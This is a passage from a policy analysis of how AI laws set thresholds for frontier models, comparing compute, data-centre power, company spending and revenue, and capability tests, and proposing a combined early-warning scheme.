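If the regulator doubled the compute threshold by 2029 to relieve smaller developers, the equivalent power threshold would still fall, from 26 MW to 19 MW. To keep the two equivalent, the power threshold has to fall whenever the compute threshold rises more slowly than chip efficiency.

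But a lower power threshold covers more ordinary cloud sites and cryptocurrency mines, and growing demand for inference will push more sites above any given level. At 0.35 MW, the rule would cover sites too small for the European Union's energy reporting rules. The regulator therefore can't lower the power threshold very far as algorithms improve. It could leave that threshold at 50 MW for early notice of construction and cover smaller sites with a threshold for the combined speed of a site's AI chips, such as 3 × 10^19 operations per second. More energy-efficient chips don't affect the speed threshold, so it would need to change only when the compute threshold did.

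### Statutes, regulations and reviews

A threshold written into a statute gives companies the most certainty. They know it when they plan a run, and a court is less likely to strike it down than one set by an agency's regulation. But only the legislature can change it. Lobbying is most intense while the bill is pending, as in Sacks's campaign against the 10^25 threshold, and the side that wins may keep its preferred number in place for years.

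The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* favours neither a statutory definition nor an agency definition outright, but notes that Congress can combine them by putting a basic definition in the statute and having an agency issue and update a more detailed one. Agencies usually have more technical expertise than legislators and can act faster.

Agency rule changes are still fairly slow. A US agency normally has to publish a proposed change, take comments, answer them and then wait 30 to 60 days before the change takes effect. The process takes from several months to several years, and White House review of economically significant rules typically adds several months. In 18 months, at the rates in the example, the largest training run would grow nearly fivefold, and the operations needed to reach a given ability would fall by a factor of five.

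An agency can skip some rulemaking steps for "good cause", and BIS waived the usual 30-day wait when it restricted chip exports to China in October 2023. Congress can also shorten the comment period or set a deadline for the final rule. These shortcuts would give companies less time to object to a mistake, which matters less when a rule requires them to file a notice than when it requires them to stop selling a model.

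In the 1990s, US export controls defined a supercomputer by a threshold of theoretical operations per second. Commercial machines soon reached the threshold, and the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly to avoid hurting American manufacturers. Eventually the measure became obsolete, and in the institute's assessment the controls were ineffective at best for several years. An agency that can change only the number in a threshold, not the measure, would have the same problem if training compute stopped tracking a model's ability.

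A statute should therefore expressly let the agency change the measure as well as the number. Clear wording has mattered more since *Loper Bright* (2024), in which the Supreme Court ended the rule that judges must accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The institute illustrates the change with a dispute over "small electric motors". In 2010 the Energy Department decided that the term included motors of up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that motors above 1 horsepower were not small. They lost because the court deferred to the department, but they would have a better chance today. The statute also needs to state the agency's goal, since courts may object to an open-ended power over an important industry.

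Scheduled reviews make it harder for officials to ignore an outdated number. California's technology department must assess the state's definition of a frontier model by 1 January 2027, according to Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn. Because the 10^26 figure is in the statute, the legislature would still have to pass any change.

The original FRONTIER Act gives the agency more power over the thresholds, but only to raise them, as *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* also points out. Under the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, the new Under Secretary for AI Security would review the thresholds at least every two years and would have to give at least 180 days' notice before raising them.

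The power only to raise the threshold conflicts with the bill's instruction that the Under Secretary aim to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking account of "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". If better algorithms made models trained with 3 × 10^25 operations dangerous, the Under Secretary would have to publish a finding on whether to raise the threshold but could not lower it to cover those models. The restriction does protect small companies from a sudden expansion of the rule, but an annual review that could move the threshold in either direction, with a long notice period for any reduction, would protect them nearly as well.

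### The European Union's power to amend

The AI Act lets the European Commission change its threshold of 10^25 operations, and add benchmarks and other indicators, as algorithms and hardware improve, but it sets no formula for doing so. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it periodically.

That advice made sense when the main worry was that too many models would exceed 10^25. It looks less attractive after Sam McCandlish's disclosure, because a threshold of 10^26 would no longer automatically cover most of the Claude models released in 2026. Anthropic, meanwhile, wants American lawmakers to move from 10^26 to 10^25, so adopting both proposals would swap the American and European thresholds.

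An outdated threshold does less damage in Europe because exceeding it creates only a presumption of systemic risk. A developer can argue that its model doesn't pose such a risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold that has equivalent capabilities or impact. This gives companies less certainty and shifts some of the lobbying from the number to individual models. But it also lets the Commission respond to one unusually capable model without changing the rule for everyone.

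### Automatic formulas

Congress could avoid repeated decisions by writing a formula into the law, such as raising the threshold by a fixed percentage each year, though no known AI law does this. Companies could calculate the threshold a decade ahead, it would change on time, and lobbyists would have little to argue about once the formula was law.

The risk is that the forecast behind the formula is wrong. If Executive Order 14110 had raised its threshold fourfold a year from October 2023, in line with the trend at the time, the threshold would have reached about 7 × 10^27 operations by December 2026. That is seven times Sacks's figure for leading models, so the order would probably have covered nobody. If the order had lowered the threshold by a factor of three each year to follow algorithmic progress, it would now be about 3 × 10^24, and many more start-ups would have to report.

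A formula can also use the size of recent runs. For example, the rule could cover every run above a tenth of the largest one developers reported in the previous year. On Sacks's figure, the threshold would currently be 10^26 FLOP. The number of covered companies would probably stay fairly steady, and nobody would have to predict how fast runs will grow.

However, this would make the threshold depend on what one company does. If a single developer trained a model with 10^28 operations, the threshold would rise to 10^27 the next year and exempt rivals whose models had become no safer. The agency would also have to publish the new threshold, which would reveal the size of the largest run. Rounding the threshold to the nearest power of ten would hide most of that detail but make each change at least tenfold. Companies would lobby over counting rules, because a broader count of the largest run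 would raise the threshold for everyone.

A relative threshold helps a government identify the developers at the frontier, but it is a poor way to find models that can help someone build a weapon, because a model doesn't become less dangerous when a competitor trains a larger one. The regulator could reduce this problem by keeping 10^26 FLOP as a maximum and using the formula only to lower the threshold when the largest runs get smaller.

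### Company spending and revenue

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the company instead of the model. Their sample wording covers a developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They compare this with banking law, which often sets requirements by the size of the institution because financial products change too quickly.

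A compute threshold can miss capable models such as OpenAI's o1-mini, released in September 2024. The model beat many larger ones at mathematics and programming but was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. A threshold based on spending would cover the developer of such a model however efficiently it trained.

The test would also let a regulator address dangers that don't come from any one model. A foreign government might steal a training method, or an employee might sabotage the company's safety systems. Hundreds of small models working together might be more dangerous than one large model above the threshold. The law also would not have to define when a modified model becomes a new one, because the company would report major changes whether or not it called the result a new model.

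A test based on planned spending can take effect before a training run starts, because the company already knows its budget. But an annual budget doesn't show when a particular run will begin. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest regular disclosures, plus extra ones when a company makes a decision likely to increase capability substantially. An early-warning rule would still need something like a compute threshold so that the company knows which training runs to announce in advance.

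Existing texts set the company tests at very different levels:

| Text | Company test | Period |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (upper tier) | Revenue above $500 million | Previous year |
| Original FRONTIER Act, large developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending | 36 months |
| Original FRONTIER Act, very large developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending | 36 months |
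| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample | More than $1 billion in AI research and development | One calendar year, past or planned |

Revenue is the weaker measure for this purpose. A laboratory that has raised billions from investors but has no revenue would fall outside California's upper tier, however powerful its models are. It would also fall outside both of the FRONTIER Act's upper tiers, because the bill requires high revenue as well as high spending.

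A spending threshold would cover that laboratory, but $1 billion a year is too high to replace a threshold of 10^26 operations. At $140 million a run, a company could spend $840 million on six runs of that size in a year without being covered. A threshold of $140 million a year would cover that company, but it would also cover many companies that spend that much on salaries and small experiments.

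A company could try to avoid a spending test by dividing its research among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that so few firms are at the frontier that a fake division would be obvious. The FRONTIER Act adds up the spending of affiliates, regardless of how it is recorded in their accounts. A developer that gets its computing from an investor in exchange for shares is a harder case, because it might argue that it had paid very little. The test should therefore value donated or exchanged computing at market prices.

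Dollar thresholds also become outdated, but Ball and Ramakrishnan are probably right to expect them to need fewer changes than compute thresholds. They argue that the leading companies change more slowly than their models, and that legislators can follow company budgets more easily than training methods.

The more serious weakness, which Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge, is that dangerous abilities may spread to companies well behind the frontier. A test designed to find the biggest spenders would then miss many of the developers whose models have those abilities. A test of research spending also cannot replace the 50 MW threshold, because the operator of a large site may rent out all its chips and do no AI research.

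### Measured capabilities

Testing what a model can do catches the efficient and distilled models that a compute threshold misses. Executive Order 14110 included a definition based on capability alongside its numerical thresholds. It covered models that could, for example, make it substantially easier for non-experts to create biological weapons, even if safeguards stopped ordinary users from getting that help.

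The main drawback is timing, since most of the evidence comes after training. The expected-performance test in the May 2024 version of California's SB 1047 was a partial exception, because developers can predict a model's performance before training by testing smaller models. The test's benchmark was a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations, so it would also have adjusted automatically as algorithms improved. But unless the statute expressly let an agency calculate the equivalent number of operations each year, a company could challenge the agency's figure in court.

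Capability tests can overstate the danger if a model does well on exam questions but can't help with a real attack, and understate it if the testers don't draw out the model's full ability. Developers also have reason to produce low scores. Ball and Ramakrishnan's strongest objection is that if dangerous results trigger regulation, companies gain by not looking for them. The government currently depends on those companies for much of what it knows about the risks.

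A regulator can avoid that incentive by using other criteria, such as compute or company size, to decide who must test, and using the test results only to decide what happens next. Skipping the tests would then violate the law rather than exempt the developer from it.

Another option is to treat unfamiliar models differently from familiar ones. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, the Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of chemicals made in the United States, and any chemical not on it counts as new. The institute suggests that a definition of frontier models could work similarly, covering a model only until regulators understood it. This could relieve companies behind the frontier without raising the threshold for everyone else. Regulators would have to decide which models were new, since a developer might describe a new model as a minor variation on an old one. They would also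 know too little about a model still in training to exempt it.

### Combining the tests

When a rule covers only training runs that meet both a compute threshold and a cost threshold, the two have to be updated together. The final version of SB 1047 would have allowed a state agency to change the compute threshold starting in 2027, but the bill fixed the cost threshold at $100 million. If the agency had lowered the compute threshold to 10^25 FLOP because algorithms had improved, a run of that size would still have been exempt because it costs only about $14 million.

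Giving each test its own duty is usually safer. The US Treasury's rule on investment in Chinese AI companies, in force since January 2025, does this with compute alone. Investors must notify the Treasury of certain deals involving models above 10^23 operations, and certain deals above 10^25 are prohibited. If the lower threshold is slightly wrong, an investor only has to do some extra paperwork, so the Treasury can set it cautiously.

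Separate duties also weaken the incentive to stay just below a threshold. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn warn that developers might stop training early to avoid regulation, and so release more error-prone models. Few developers would stop early just to avoid BIS's estimated 333 hours of reporting a year, since a run at the threshold costs about $140 million. Developers would have a much stronger reason to stop if crossing the threshold meant six weeks of testing before release.

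For an early-warning rule, a workable combination would be:

1. Any developer gives notice before a run above 10^26 operations, whatever its size or revenue.
2. A developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI also gives notice of runs above 10^25.
3. Operators report sites above 50 MW, or above the limit on combined chip speed.
4. Test results determine which models need stronger safeguards or a delay before release.
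5. The agency can designate a model below the compute thresholds if it has evidence of dangerous abilities, and the developer can appeal.

The first three use numbers that a company can calculate in advance, which largely addresses Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn's concern that a test with several subjective parts would create too much uncertainty and discourage innovation. The spending test in the second spares start-ups, but its threshold of 10^25 FLOP would need the most frequent review, because better algorithms will make it outdated first.

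A small company that trains a highly capable model with 5 × 10^24 operations on a rented 5 MW cluster would still not have to notify the government. The government could designate the model under the fifth rule, but it would probably not learn of the model until the company released it.
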